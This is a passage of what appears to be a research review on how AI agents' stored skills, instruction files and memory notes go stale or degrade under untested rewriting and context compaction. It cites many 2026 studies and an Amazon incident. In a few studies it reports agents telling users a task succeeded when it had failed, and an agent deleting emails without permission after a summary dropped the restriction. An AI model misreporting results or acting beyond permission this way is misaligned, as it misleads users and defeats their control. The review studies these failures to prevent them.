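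Corrections can also spread between agents if the system gives them a route. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) describes agents that publish their work in a shared log and add revised files as new entries. In 80.3% of 720 agent histories, the agent later imported a revised version of a file it had already used. If an orchestrator has already summarised a result and passed it on, it has to send another round of briefs to correct it. Both arrangements depend on an agent proposing a correction, which the agents in Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment never did.

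### An outdated wiki at Amazon

In March 2026, Amazon issued a public statement about several recent incidents at its online shop. In one of them, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company said that only this incident involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It described the cause as unrelated to AI, saying its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader effect than it should have.

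*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), published in Fortune, covers the wider dispute. According to the Financial Times, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage during which shoppers could not check out or see their account information and product prices. The newspaper also reported that an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about them.

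CNBC reported that a senior Amazon executive planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the online store. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

Fortune's headline connects the website's failure to the advice from the wiki, but neither the article nor Amazon's statement establishes whether that advice caused the six-hour outage or another incident. They also don't identify the wiki page or describe the advice. The word "inferred" leaves open whether the page contained the wrong instruction or the tool drew a wrong conclusion from old information.

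Amazon's account shows that the engineer acted on the advice without noticing it was inaccurate. The company does not say whether the tool showed the engineer which page it had used or how old the page was. It says it has addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance, but not whether anyone corrected the wiki.

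## How stored skills fail after a change and how they are repaired

A stale skill can give an agent the wrong way to do a whole task, rather than the one wrong fact or rule it would get from a stale line in AGENTS.md. Suppose the online shop has a skill called issue-refund. An agent following its SKILL.md finds the order, calculates the refund, runs a script that sends the amount to the payment service, and emails the customer. A reference file contains a sample request for 19.99. When the shop switches to integer cents, the calculation, the script and the sample all become wrong. If a developer corrects only SKILL.md, the agent will calculate 1999 and pass it to a script that still treats the number as dollars.

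An agent loads a skill only when the skill's description seems to match the task, so a stale skill affects fewer tasks than a stale instruction file. But a correct skill doesn't help if the agent loads a different one.

Skills can also depend on each other. If the shop's skill for cancelling orders calls issue-refund as its last step, a change to the refund skill's input can break cancellations even though nobody has changed the cancellation skill.

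### When a stale skill is worse than none

In *When Agent Skills Go Stale*, Soatto (2026) compared how well skills worked before and after a change in the agents' environment, in four task settings and with two models. Some skills that had helped before the change later lowered task success by over 10 percentage points or raised the cost of a task by nearly 40%, compared with having no skill.

In other cases, agents succeeded as often as before but the skill saved them less work. A team that tracks only success rates would miss this. The size of the effect depended on which details were out of date and how well the agent could compensate by observing its environment. The 10-point and 40% figures describe bad cases, so a typical stale skill may do less harm.

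Agents can still fail after a change even when they have current information. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents used a service whose interface had changed since they gained experience with it. For example, some versions numbered January as month 1 and others as month 0. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed.

| Agent's experience of the service | Incomplete documentation | Complete documentation |
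|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 88–100% |
| From the current version | 100% | 100% |
| From an earlier version | 23% | 26–49% |

With incomplete documentation, the agents with outdated experience always used the old meaning in their first write to the service. Complete documentation helped them most when the tool's definition listed a field under its new name, but even then about half of the tasks failed. One definition listed the field as "guests", but the agent wrote "attendees".

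The service accepted these calls, so the agents reported success. One agent told its user that it had created an event with Paul and Maya as attendees, but the service had stored the event without participants. Unlike the outdated paths that Mehtiyev and colleagues tested, these calls produced no error, so the agents had little reason to doubt what they had learned.

### Changed pages and blocked actions

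*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) compared several kinds of website change, using 355 tasks on three systems: GitLab, which hosts code; Magento, which runs online shops; and WordPress, which publishes websites. Four methods learned skills on the original version of each site. The researchers then tested each method on that version and on a newer one or, for WordPress, a different visual theme. The tasks and data stayed the same.

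They also made two artificial changes to each version. One altered the pages' appearance and the underlying code that agents use to find buttons and fields. The other covered the page with a pop-up that blocked every click until the agent dismissed it. The pop-up appeared once per task. These are the average success rates of the four methods:

| Artificial change | Original version | Newer version or different theme |
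|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 36% |
| Altered appearance and page code | 41% | 29% |
| Pop-up that blocks the page | 22% | 15% |

Changing the appearance lowered performance by about 5 or 6 percentage points, and moving to a newer version or theme lowered it by about 11. The pop-up lowered it by 20 to 24 points, so blocking actions reduced performance far more than changing pages did.

Much of that damage probably had little to do with the skills. ASI and WALT, two of the four methods, used a learned skill fewer than 0.3 times per task on average in every condition, so at least seven in ten of their tasks involved no skill. The comparison also lacks an agent without skills, which might have had just as much trouble with pop-ups. And a stored procedure is still correct when a pop-up appears, because the agent only has to close it and carry on.

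Runs also failed differently with pop-ups than on the newer version. Among the Magento tasks that ASI had solved on the original version and then failed after a change, 26 of 29 failed runs with pop-ups used up all their steps, compared with 6 of 13 on the newer version. In one of these tasks, the agent had to add up the payments for the last five completed orders. On the original version, it opened the list of orders and found the total in five steps. On the newer version, it reported an outdated figure after a single action, an error that is harder to notice than a run that never finishes.

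Chen and colleagues recovered part of the loss without editing any skill. Their method proposes up to two actions at each step and uses the current page to judge which will work. With the same skills and GPT-5 mini as the model, it raised ASI's average success rate from 37.9% to 41.3%. The largest gain came with pop-ups on the original sites, where the rate rose from 26.7% to 33.2%. This suggests that agents need to handle temporary obstacles as they arise, and that skills need to be corrected when a change is lasting.

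### Repairing only the part that changed

Rewriting a stale skill from scratch puts its correct parts at risk. Soatto proposes selective maintenance, which repairs only the content that conflicts with the new environment. Nobody has to describe the change to it. The method works as follows:

1. **Replay:** It repeats checks from earlier successful runs, without any additional model calls.
2. **Find conflicts:** It looks for differences from the earlier results and verifies whether each one conflicts with the skill. If the shop's payment service adds a field that the refund skill never uses, the reply is different but the skill is still correct.
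3. **Repair:** It changes the affected content and leaves the rest.
4. **Validate:** It checks that the update works.
5. **Rebuild:** If a local repair is not enough, it rebuilds the skill.

Maintenance raised accuracy by up to 67 percentage points and reduced the number of steps by up to 37%, compared with continued use of the stale skill. The accuracy gain can be much larger than the 10-point loss because the loss is measured against using no skill and the gain against using the stale one. For example, if agents completed 30% of tasks without a skill, 20% with a stale skill and 87% with a repaired one, the loss would be 10 points and the gain 67.

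Replays can find a change only if an earlier run checked what changed. If no successful run at the shop refunded a gift card, a replay will not reveal that gift cards now need a different request. Some checks also have side effects. The shop would need a test account, because replaying a real refund could pay the customer twice.

### Checking a skill's assumptions

A program can also check the text of a skill for outdated assumptions without running the skill. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such program, SkillGuard. It defines an environment contract as a testable assumption about the outside world that must hold for the skill to work, such as the address of a service, the version of a package or the name of a setting.

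Many details in a skill are not contracts. A version number matters if the skill installs version 2.1 of a package, but not if a comment only mentions that somebody once tried that version. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever a version or web address changes will therefore raise many false alarms.

SkillGuard stores each detail as a record (t, r, v, e), where t is its type, r its role, v its value and e the passage that contains it. The role is either operational, meaning that the skill depends on the value, or incidental. The program then takes these steps:

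1. It searches the skill for 15 families of text patterns, including web addresses, package versions and environment variables.
2. A language model adds assumptions that the patterns miss, such as the expected format of a reply, and assigns the roles. With one of the models, the median skill had 22 records.
3. The program discards the incidental records. It compares the others with a list of known changes or with live sources, such as package registries. It reports a violation if an operational record matches the old value of a change of a compatible type.
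4. For each violation, a model receives the skill, the failed record and, where available, the old and new values. It writes two possible repairs, and SkillGuard keeps the first that passes a check.

The benchmark for SkillGuard contains 281 changes that make a skill outdated. Only 107 come from real registries and changelogs. The model Qwen3.6-Plus generated plausible changes for the other 174, which the researchers validated with a second model and evidence from registries. Another 599 cases contain no harmful change, though some alter a version or address that the skill merely mentions. The table compares SkillGuard, using its best model, with other methods.

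| Method | Harmful changes found | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency scanner | 11% | 10% |
| Text search for old values | 30% | 0% |
| Testing every address and version | 30% | 40% |
| SkillGuard | 76% | 0% |
| Simulated run of the whole skill | 100% | 0% |

The last row is an upper limit that assumes a complete working environment for every skill. SkillGuard's main strength is its lack of false alarms, because developers soon ignore a monitor that often raises them.

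The 76% figure is less certain. SkillGuard found 32 of 42 changes, and it had a list of the old and new values. It got this result with Qwen3.6-Plus, the model that had also proposed the artificial changes. With the other four models, it found between 24% and 62%.

A scan of 49 real skills is a better guide to practical use, because SkillGuard had no list of changes. The researchers had already labelled 22 of the skills as outdated, and SkillGuard found 12 of them. It also flagged two skills labelled as up to date, which a later review judged to be outdated.

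SkillGuard repaired 25 of the 32 violations it found, or 78%. A model told only that "the skill is stale" succeeded in 2 of 20 cases. A plain description of the change raised this to 12 of 20, and the remaining difference from SkillGuard could be due to chance. Most of the benefit may therefore come from telling the model what changed, in whatever form.

A repair counted as successful if the new value appeared in the skill and the old one was gone. This test works for a web address, but it does not prove that the procedure runs. Of the 42 changes, SkillGuard detected and repaired all eight that involved an address or a version number. It detected two of the three changes to authentication, the way a program proves its identity to a service, and repaired neither. Such a change often requires new steps, and replacing a value does not add them.

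### Updating skills after a software release

A software release can trigger skill maintenance at a known time, and it comes with an exact record of the code changes. In *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026), agents had to use that record to update skills. The benchmark covers 105 real releases from 57 public repositories, mostly AI software. Models wrote the original skills from the code as it stood before each release, and an expert selected, revised and verified them.

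Each agent received the old skills and the full code difference between the two releases, and had 50 turns to edit the skills. To score the result, the researchers identified every line in the old skills that the code difference proved wrong. The median set of skills had 92 such lines.

Recall is the share of stale lines that the agent removed or revised, and precision is the share of its changes that affected stale lines. If G is the set of stale lines and R the set of old lines that the agent changed, the combined score is:

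F₁ = 2 |G ∩ R| / (|G| + |R|)

Suppose 92 lines are stale and an agent changes 120 lines, including 70 of the stale ones. Its recall is 76%, its precision 58% and its F₁ 66%. The six models in the study, which newer ones have since replaced, scored as follows:

| Model | F₁ | Affected files located | Lines changed per stale line | Changed lines that were not stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.7% | 95% | 1.01 | 24% |
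| GLM-5.1 | 64.3% | 95% | 1.01 | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8% | 93% | 2.84 | 44% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 47.0% | 74% | 0.60 | 29% |
| Doubao-Seed2-pro | 39.8% | 53% | 0.42 | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 29.9% | 51% | 0.30 | 23% |

The three weakest models often missed affected files and changed too little. MiniMax-M2.5 also ran out of turns in 69% of its runs. GPT-5.4 changed too much. It removed or revised 75% of the stale lines, more than any other model, but changed almost three lines for every stale one.

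Unnecessary edits are not always harmful. Rewording a correct line lowers precision even if the new line is also correct. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the quality of the finished skills, and both ranked GPT-5.4's skills second, above GLM-5.1's.

To test how much of the difficulty lay in finding the right files, the researchers told agents which files were affected for 20 of the hardest releases. The average F₁ rose from 32.8% to 45.0%. The agents still had to work out which lines were wrong, and often failed.

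Duan and colleagues selected releases that had made skills stale, so their study does not show how often releases do this. They also did not test whether agents completed more tasks with the updated skills.

Deleting the skills and letting agents read the code would avoid this maintenance. In a small test with GPT-5.4 on tasks from ten of the repositories, reading the code worked as well as using an up-to-date skill. Human graders gave the results 8.64 out of 10 with the code and 8.68 with the skill, compared with 5.88 when the model had neither. But reading the code took about 273,000 tokens per task, while using the skill took 52,000. A team could weigh the roughly 220,000 tokens saved per task against the work of keeping the skill up to date. Deletion may be the better choice for a skill that agents rarely use.

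### Tests that protect old behaviour

An edit that corrects one use of a skill can break another. A regression test checks for this by repeating something that used to work. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) attaches such tests to each skill and runs them whenever an agent proposes to change that skill.

A model writes the tests from a sample of up to 64 earlier runs that used the skill, including failed ones. By default, each skill has eight tests of three types:

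- **Outcome tests** check the final answer.
- **Trace tests** check the steps that led to the answer, such as whether the agent converted the data before calling a tool.
- **Negative tests** fail if the agent repeats a pattern from an earlier failed run.

The model also marks each test as critical or as a warning. A program decides the result unless it can't, for example because two differently worded answers may mean the same thing. In those cases, a model judges the result five times and the majority judgment is used.

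The system then handles a proposed edit in four steps:

1. It runs the new version on all the tests and accepts it if every test passes.
2. If too large a share of the tests fail and are critical, it rejects the edit and keeps the old version.
3. Otherwise, it shows the model that proposed the edit which input failed, what should have happened and what happened instead. The model revises the skill, and the same tests run again.
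4. If any test still fails after a fixed number of revisions, the old version stays.

In one example, a skill searches for text passages, removes duplicates and ranks the rest. An edit introduced a better ranking method but dropped the step that removed duplicates. When the search returned no duplicates, the final answers matched the old ones and the outcome tests passed. A trace test detected the missing step, and the model restored it while keeping the new ranking method.

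This was tried with four methods of revising skills on three benchmarks. After a long series of edits, accuracy on old tasks was 8.3 to 11.4 percentage points higher than without the tests. Accuracy on new tasks was 0.8 to 1.5 points lower, because the tests also blocked or delayed some useful edits. The tests added about 14% to the cost.

When the model wrote tests with the proposed edit in view, 24% of the accepted versions broke something that had worked before, compared with 9% when the tests stayed fixed during the repair. A model that has seen the edit may write tests that suit it, just as tests written from a stale brief suit the stale code.

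Eight tests can't cover every use of a skill. Yi and colleagues give a limit on the damage that an accepted edit can do to old tasks:

average loss ≤ 1 − Cov

Here Cov is the share of old tasks that the tests protect. The success rate on a protected task doesn't fall, while an unprotected task can at worst go from certain success to certain failure. The researchers estimate coverage at 71% to 89%, depending on how the system maintains its tests, so the overall success rate on old tasks could fall by up to 29 percentage points. The formula assumes that the tests are always right and that only one skill changes at a time, but two edits can each pass their own tests and still fail together.

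These experiments mainly concern skills that agents revise to suit new tasks. If the environment has changed, the old behaviour may itself be wrong. For example, a test written before the shop switched to integer cents would pass only if the refund skill sent 19.99, so the corrected skill, which sends 1999, would fail. The system can drop such a test when the skill's new answer matches one known to be correct, but somebody has to supply that correct answer.

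A test can also fail when the skill's text is correct. *Skill Coverage* (2026) distinguishes tasks that fail because the skill lacks the necessary knowledge from tasks that fail because the agent did not follow an instruction already in the skill. Adding text can help when knowledge is missing, but when the agent did not follow an existing instruction, it would only make the skill longer. A maintainer might instead move the instruction to an earlier step or require the agent to show that it has carried it out.

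### Smaller edits and their side effects

An edit that changes less text can break less. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) tests this with a benchmark that pairs each change with two groups of tasks: affected tasks, which the change breaks, and protected tasks, which still work. A good repair should fix the affected tasks without breaking the protected ones. The benchmark applies updates one after another, so it can show whether a mistake in one version carries over into later ones.

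The study's own method, CoordinateClosure, edits only the part of the skill that the change concerns, then checks the parts that depend on the edited text. Finally, it runs the edited skill and keeps the edit only if the skill works.

The study compared this method with rewriting everything at each update, across four sequences of changes with 64 checkpoints in total. The restricted edits used 95.6% fewer tokens and left the skills in the expected state at all 64 checkpoints, compared with 56 for the full rewrites.

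The difference of eight checkpoints is weaker evidence than it may seem, because checkpoints in one sequence are not independent. A single bad rewrite can spoil several later checkpoints. The changes were also controlled and designed to be reproducible, and real changes may be harder to confine to one part of a skill. Changing the shop's refund amount, for example, means editing SKILL.md, the script and the sample request.

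Testing every dependent task after each edit could require many test runs. The study cut the number by 75% by skipping tests that the edit couldn't affect, without changing any decision to accept or reject an edit. Skipping all tests is risky, however, because repeated rewriting without them made skills worse in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), which the next section describes.

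### Faults in the library as a whole

A collection of skills can work badly even if each skill is correct. Suppose one developer at the shop writes issue-refund and another, unaware of it, writes return-payment. Both work until the shop switches to integer cents. If someone then corrects only issue-refund, agents that pick return-payment will keep sending the wrong amounts, and testing issue-refund won't reveal the problem.

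Duplicates also make it harder to choose the right skill. Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, use "skill shadowing" to mean failures that occur when an agent picks the wrong skill from a larger library. They separated this from the effect of the longer context that more skills require. Skill shadowing increased with library size and contributed significantly to the fall in performance, while the effect of the longer context was too small to distinguish from zero.

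This agrees with McMillan's finding that a longer CLAUDE.md did not make Claude Code less likely to follow a rule. It also means shortening each skill's text would probably not solve the problem. The shop would gain more by merging its two refund skills or giving them clearly different descriptions.

Better retrieval can help too. Zhou and colleagues report that, in a system called SkillRouter, a skill's full text was a better guide to whether it fits a task than its name or description. A separate program could search the full texts and give the agent a short list of skills. The agent's context would then stay small, and a vague description would do less harm.

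Duan and colleagues briefly describe two projects on maintaining whole skill libraries. SkillOps treats accumulated faults in a library as technical debt, the software term for shortcuts and neglected repairs that make later work harder. It uses typed contracts, which formally state what each skill needs and provides, and a graph of how the skills connect. At the shop, such a graph would link the cancellation skill to issue-refund, so that a change to one prompts a check of the other. Library Drift examines how retrieval gets worse when agents keep adding skills to their own library and nothing controls its growth.

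A missing check is another fault that can spread through a library. If issue-refund doesn't verify its result, every skill that uses it may pass on a wrong refund. Adding one check to issue-refund that compares the refund with the amount the customer paid would protect all of them.

Cleaning up a library can cause new faults, because a duplicate may handle a case that the other skill doesn't. Yi and colleagues use regression tests to catch these faults. A merged skill must pass the tests of both originals, and when an agent proposes to delete a skill, the remaining library must still pass its tests. If return-payment is the only skill that handles gift cards and has a test for them, the shop can't delete it until issue-refund handles them too.

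A team also needs to know which skills are still worth keeping. *Before the Next Rollout* (2026) measures a skill's value as its marginal utility, which is the expected success rate with the skill minus the rate with a version that lacks the skill's guidance for the task. If agents complete 80% of refunds with issue-refund and 78% without its guidance, the skill adds only 2 percentage points. This value can change when the model changes, even if the skill's text and the environment stay the same. Old test results are therefore a poor reason to keep a skill after a model update, but repeating the comparison for every skill in a large library requires many additional runs.

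## What is lost when models rewrite skills without testing them

A model can merge a skill's repeated lines, shorten its explanations and fix its formatting in about a minute, so a developer with a long, messy skill has good reason to delegate the work. The repair methods in the previous section ran each edited skill and rejected edits that broke it, but many teams can't do this. The online shop, for example, may have no past refunds with known correct results to test against. Someone who shortens a skill or adapts it to another model rarely has tasks that a program can check.

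Some tools accept a rewritten skill without testing it. Nous Research's Hermes Agent does so by default, according to *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*. The study examined whether untested rewriting improves a skill written by an expert, by filling gaps and correcting mistakes, or removes the knowledge that made it useful.

### Thirty rounds of rewriting

The researchers gave six models a skill, a one-sentence statement of its topic, and an instruction to find problems and improve the text. The models saw no tasks and no results. Over thirty rounds, each rewrite replaced the previous version. Each model then used the skills it had rewritten, so it could benefit from any wording that suited it.

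The models were GPT-5.6-Luna, GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Flash. They attempted 87 multi-step tasks from SkillsBench, in fields such as finance, office work and software engineering. They also answered 760 logic questions from LogicBench and did 1,100 medical calculations from MedCalc-Bench.

| Average success rate of the six models | SkillsBench | LogicBench | MedCalc-Bench |
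|---|---|---|---|
| Original skill | 40.2% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| After one rewrite | 33.1% | 81.0% | 84.8% |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| No skill | Not tested | About 71% | 81.1% |

On SkillsBench, the first rewrite lowered scores by 7.1 percentage points, about half of the 14.6 points lost after thirty. Only MiMo-V2.5-Pro did better after one rewrite, by two tasks, and it had lost 11.5 points after thirty. On the other two benchmarks, models scored about the same with skills rewritten thirty times as with no skill.

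Extra attempts did not make up for the loss. GPT-5.6-Luna ran every SkillsBench task at least 16 times with both the original skill and the final rewrite. It solved an estimated 75.3% of tasks at least once in 16 attempts with the original, and 63.2% with the rewrite.

Rewriting did even more damage to process documents. Two of the models rewrote the policies that customer-service agents follow in a simulated airline and shop. After thirty rounds, GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate fell from 64.0% to 25.6%, and GPT-6.1-Sol's from 72.6% to 18.9%. This test covered only two policies, but they resemble the online shop's refund rules more than a skill for medical calculations does.

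### What a model would write unaided

To see which content disappeared, the researchers estimated what each model would write about a topic by itself, which they call the model's prior. Each model wrote ten skills from the one-sentence topic without seeing the expert's text. The researchers then split the expert's skill into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and code blocks, and a judging model counted how many of the model's ten skills contained each item.

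Suppose the shop's issue-refund skill contains these two lines:

- Check that the refund does not exceed the original charge.
- Refund gift cards only after the 2 a.m. settlement run, or the ledger will miss them.

If a model wrote ten refund skills of its own, it would probably include the first line in all ten and the second in none, because only people at the shop know about the settlement run. A rewrite might change the second line to "refund gift cards at a suitable time", and a later round might remove it.

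Across all models and benchmarks, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten self-written skills survived thirty rounds, compared with 23.1% of the items that appeared in none. An item counted as surviving only if the rewrite kept its full meaning, so the vague version of the gift-card line would count as lost. On SkillsBench, the rewrites dropped 53% of the lost unusual items outright, weakened 29%, and changed the rest into something different.

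The models rarely restored what they had removed. Of the unusual items lost in the first rewrite, only 6% were back after thirty rounds, compared with 30% of the other lost items. A model can write common items again from its own knowledge, but the expert's skill was the only source for the unusual ones.

Using a second model as the editor would probably not help much. On average, 82% of the items outside one model's prior were also outside another's, compared with 48% expected by chance. GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol also did worse with each other's rewrites than with the original skills.

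### Putting the lost items back

These survival rates don't prove that the missing items caused the lower scores, because a rewrite also changes the order and wording of everything else. The researchers therefore took the skills from round 30 and removed any passage that contained a weakened or altered version of a lost item. They then restored the original text of different groups of items to this common base.

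| Version of the skill | SkillsBench success rate |
|---|---|
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7% |
| With lost items that at least one self-written skill contained | 30.1% |
| With lost items that no self-written skill contained | 34.5% |
| With all lost items | 35.8% |
| Original | 40.2% |

The three restored versions differ only in which items the researchers put back, so the recovery of 8.8 points is good evidence that losing the unusual items lowered the scores. It is weaker evidence that an unusual item is worth more than a common one, because rewriting had removed more of the unusual items and restoring them therefore put back more text. Going by the reported loss rates, restoring the unusual items put back about 1.8 times as many items as restoring the common ones, and it raised the scores twice as much.

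A deletion test separates the two better. The researchers cut about 23% of the text from the original skills, once from the unusual items and once from the others. Averaged over two models, deleting unusual items lowered the success rate by 4.6 points, while deleting other items raised it by 0.6. Each version ran only once per task, and the 5.2-point difference equals four or five tasks out of 87.

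The result was clearer for the customer-service policies. Restoring the unusual items raised the success rate from 25.6% to 48.2% for GPT-5.6-Luna and from 18.9% to 37.8% for GPT-6.1-Sol. Restoring the other lost items instead gave rates of 23.2% and 19.5%, respectively.

### Marking the unusual items

The researchers used this finding to build SkillDiff, which keeps every word of the expert's skill. It finds the items that none of the ten self-written skills contains and puts a bold "FOCUS" tag on each. Below the title, it adds an instruction for the agent to carry the tagged items into its plan as written, without replacing them with a more general approach. With GPT-5.6-Luna, SkillDiff added an average of 129 words per skill. Preparing a skill takes 21 model calls, and each model needs its own version.

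SkillDiff raised the SkillsBench success rate of all six models, by 4.8 points on average. The gains ranged from 1.1 points, or one task, for Qwen3.8-Flash to 12.6 points for GPT-5.6-Luna. Four models gained three tasks or fewer, which is within the normal variation between runs. The study also has no comparison with tags on randomly chosen items, so part of the gain may come from the request to follow the skill closely.

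An unusual item can also be wrong. A model writing its own payment instructions for the shop would probably recommend integer cents, so SkillDiff would tag the stale line about floating-point numbers. An untested rewrite might well remove that line, but it could just as easily remove a correct rule about a payment partner that still requires floating-point amounts.

### Narrower edits and fewer rounds

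Few people would rewrite a skill thirty times without looking at it, although a nightly clean-up job would do so within a month. The study's instruction was also broad, and a model told to find problems and improve a skill may change something even when nothing is wrong. The skills were also good to begin with, so rewriting could do them more harm than it would do a badly written or badly outdated skill.

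More specific instructions don't remove the risk. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested models on real documents from 52 fields and paired every edit with its reverse, so that a perfect editor would end up with the original. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into files by type of expense and then merged them again. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average, compared with 3% to 6% after two.

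These edits restructured whole documents, which is harder than correcting one line in a skill. Newer models have since replaced all three. Python files were an exception, as 17 of the 19 tested models preserved them almost perfectly. These models may therefore edit a skill's scripts more reliably than its prose.

### Notes that an agent rewrites as it works

Agents also rewrite their own notes, often after every task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose notes had grown to 18,282 tokens. At the next update, the model compressed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the same model scored with no notes.

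The loss can also be gradual. In a circuit-design task described in *AnalogAgent* (2026), a prompt shrank from about 4,100 to 1,400 tokens over 30 rewrites. It kept general guidance but lost the simulator evidence that had explained earlier failures.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested which part of an update does the damage. GPT-5.4 received puzzles with correct solutions and kept notes for solving similar ones. The researchers limited what it could do at each update:

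| How the agent updated its notes | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Added notes but never changed old ones | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes but never reworded them | 64.0% |
| Added notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the full solutions instead of notes | 76.6% |

Deleting whole notes did much less harm than rewording them. Updating notes repeatedly also did harm. GPT-5.4 could solve a set of 19 puzzles without notes, and it still solved all of them after writing notes on the whole set at once. When it instead updated the notes after each puzzle, it solved only 10 of the 19 after ten rounds.

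The notes often helped at first. When Claude Sonnet 5 managed its own memory, its score rose from 40% without notes to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48% after 400 steps, a decline that a test ending at the peak would have missed.

### Summaries of long sessions

Compaction, in which a harness replaces a long conversation with a summary, is another untested rewrite. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) interrupted 200 tasks that agents had solved in all three attempts and cut each task's history to about 10% of its length. Agents then finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of 12 models. The test was strict, because agents could use only as many further steps as the successful run had needed.

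Agents lost less when their work was saved in files. In programming tasks, they succeeded more often after a late interruption (86%) than after an early one (64%), since much of the code was already on disk. In web research, where the findings existed only in the conversation, success fell from 53% to 35%.

Rules about how to work are especially easy to lose, because finished code seldom contains them. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary, two from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Forcing more frequent summaries (compaction) barely changed the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so a team that tracked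 only scores would not have noticed the missing rules.

The same study examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6% of the users' feature requirements, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user gave permission. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of them afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary had omitted the restriction. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model by current standards.

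If an orchestrator works from a summary that leaves out "do not touch the payments database", its later briefs will probably leave out that instruction too.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues extracted such restrictions separately and appended them to the summary. In their tests, ordinary summaries kept 17% of restrictions on average, while this method kept over 90%.

### Rewrites that kept or improved quality

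Shortening a skill can improve it. *SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cut the main text of 600 skills by 39% on average, and the average score on test tasks rose from 0.722 to 0.742. It keeps the rules in the main text and moves examples and background into separate files that the agent can open. It then checks that no important idea is missing, runs test tasks and restores material that a failed task needed.

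The scores come from the same tasks that guided these restorations, so they may be too favourable. In a smaller comparison on 50 skills, the originals scored 0.921, SkillReducer's shortened versions scored 0.909, and versions that a model simply compressed to the same length scored 0.866. SkillReducer's failures often involved an example that was the only place the skill specified the expected behaviour.

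*What Should a Skill Remember?* (Xing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that rewrites skills while protecting exact details such as commands, formulas and thresholds. The program chooses which kind of detail matters most for a task, rewrites the skill and copies back any protected detail the rewrite dropped. On 20 test tasks, the skills became 38% shorter, total token use fell by 7%, and quality stayed about the same (0.819 compared with 0.815). Without the copying step, quality fell to 0.776.

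One of the fixed rewriting styles tested made skills 42% shorter, but agents then used 14% more tokens on their tasks. When a skill no longer contains the command they need, agents can use more tokens exploring and debugging than they save by reading a shorter skill.

Summaries of past work can also help if the agent can still reach the full record. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), an agent kept short summaries of about 42 earlier attempts and could open the full record of any of them. After the first tenth of a run, it found improvements about 18% more often than an agent with ordinary context management, while using about a third less context.

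A model trained specifically to summarise may also lose less. *SUMONE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a summariser when another model could reconstruct hidden parts of the original history from its summary. This cut the cost of running agents by about three quarters and lowered the score by about 0.04.

### Safer automatic clean-up

The evidence favours a clean-up that proposes deleting whole items and leaves the remaining text unchanged. A developer can quickly check a list of deleted lines but can easily overlook a changed condition in a rewritten page. Each clean-up should also start from the last version a person approved. If it starts from the previous automatic version, an unusual line lost in an earlier clean-up will probably never return.

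Skills that a model writes for itself could help to sort the proposed deletions. The lines it writes every time are probably the safest to cut, because the agent is likely to follow them anyway, but untested rewriting tends to keep them. Nobody has tested this kind of clean-up on a working team's files, though the deletion test on SkillsBench gives it some support.

Restrictions need separate treatment because an agent can ignore one and still complete its task and pass the tests. A rule such as "ask before refunding more than $500" is safer in the project's main CLAUDE.md than in a conversation, because Claude Code rereads that file after compaction. A clean-up program could leave all changes to prohibitions and approval rules to a person.

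Someone who knows the project should review the lines that no model would write. At the shop, these lines would include both the rule about the 2 a.m. settlement run and the stale line about floating-point numbers. The model that listed them could not tell from the text alone which one to keep.

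## Reviewing instructions on a schedule

Someone at the shop has to check whether the settlement rule and the floating-point rule are still correct. This check is useful only if agents work better with correct instructions than with none. Experiments on whole instruction files have found little benefit from including them, so a reviewer may have reason to delete some correct lines along with the wrong ones.

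### What correct instructions are worth

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without instruction files on two sets of Python tasks. The first set, built for the study, has 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written such files. The second, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 tasks from popular repositories that had no instruction files, so a model wrote the files. The agents were Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, running four models that newer ones have since replaced.

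| Instruction file | Tasks | Average change in success rate | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | +20% |
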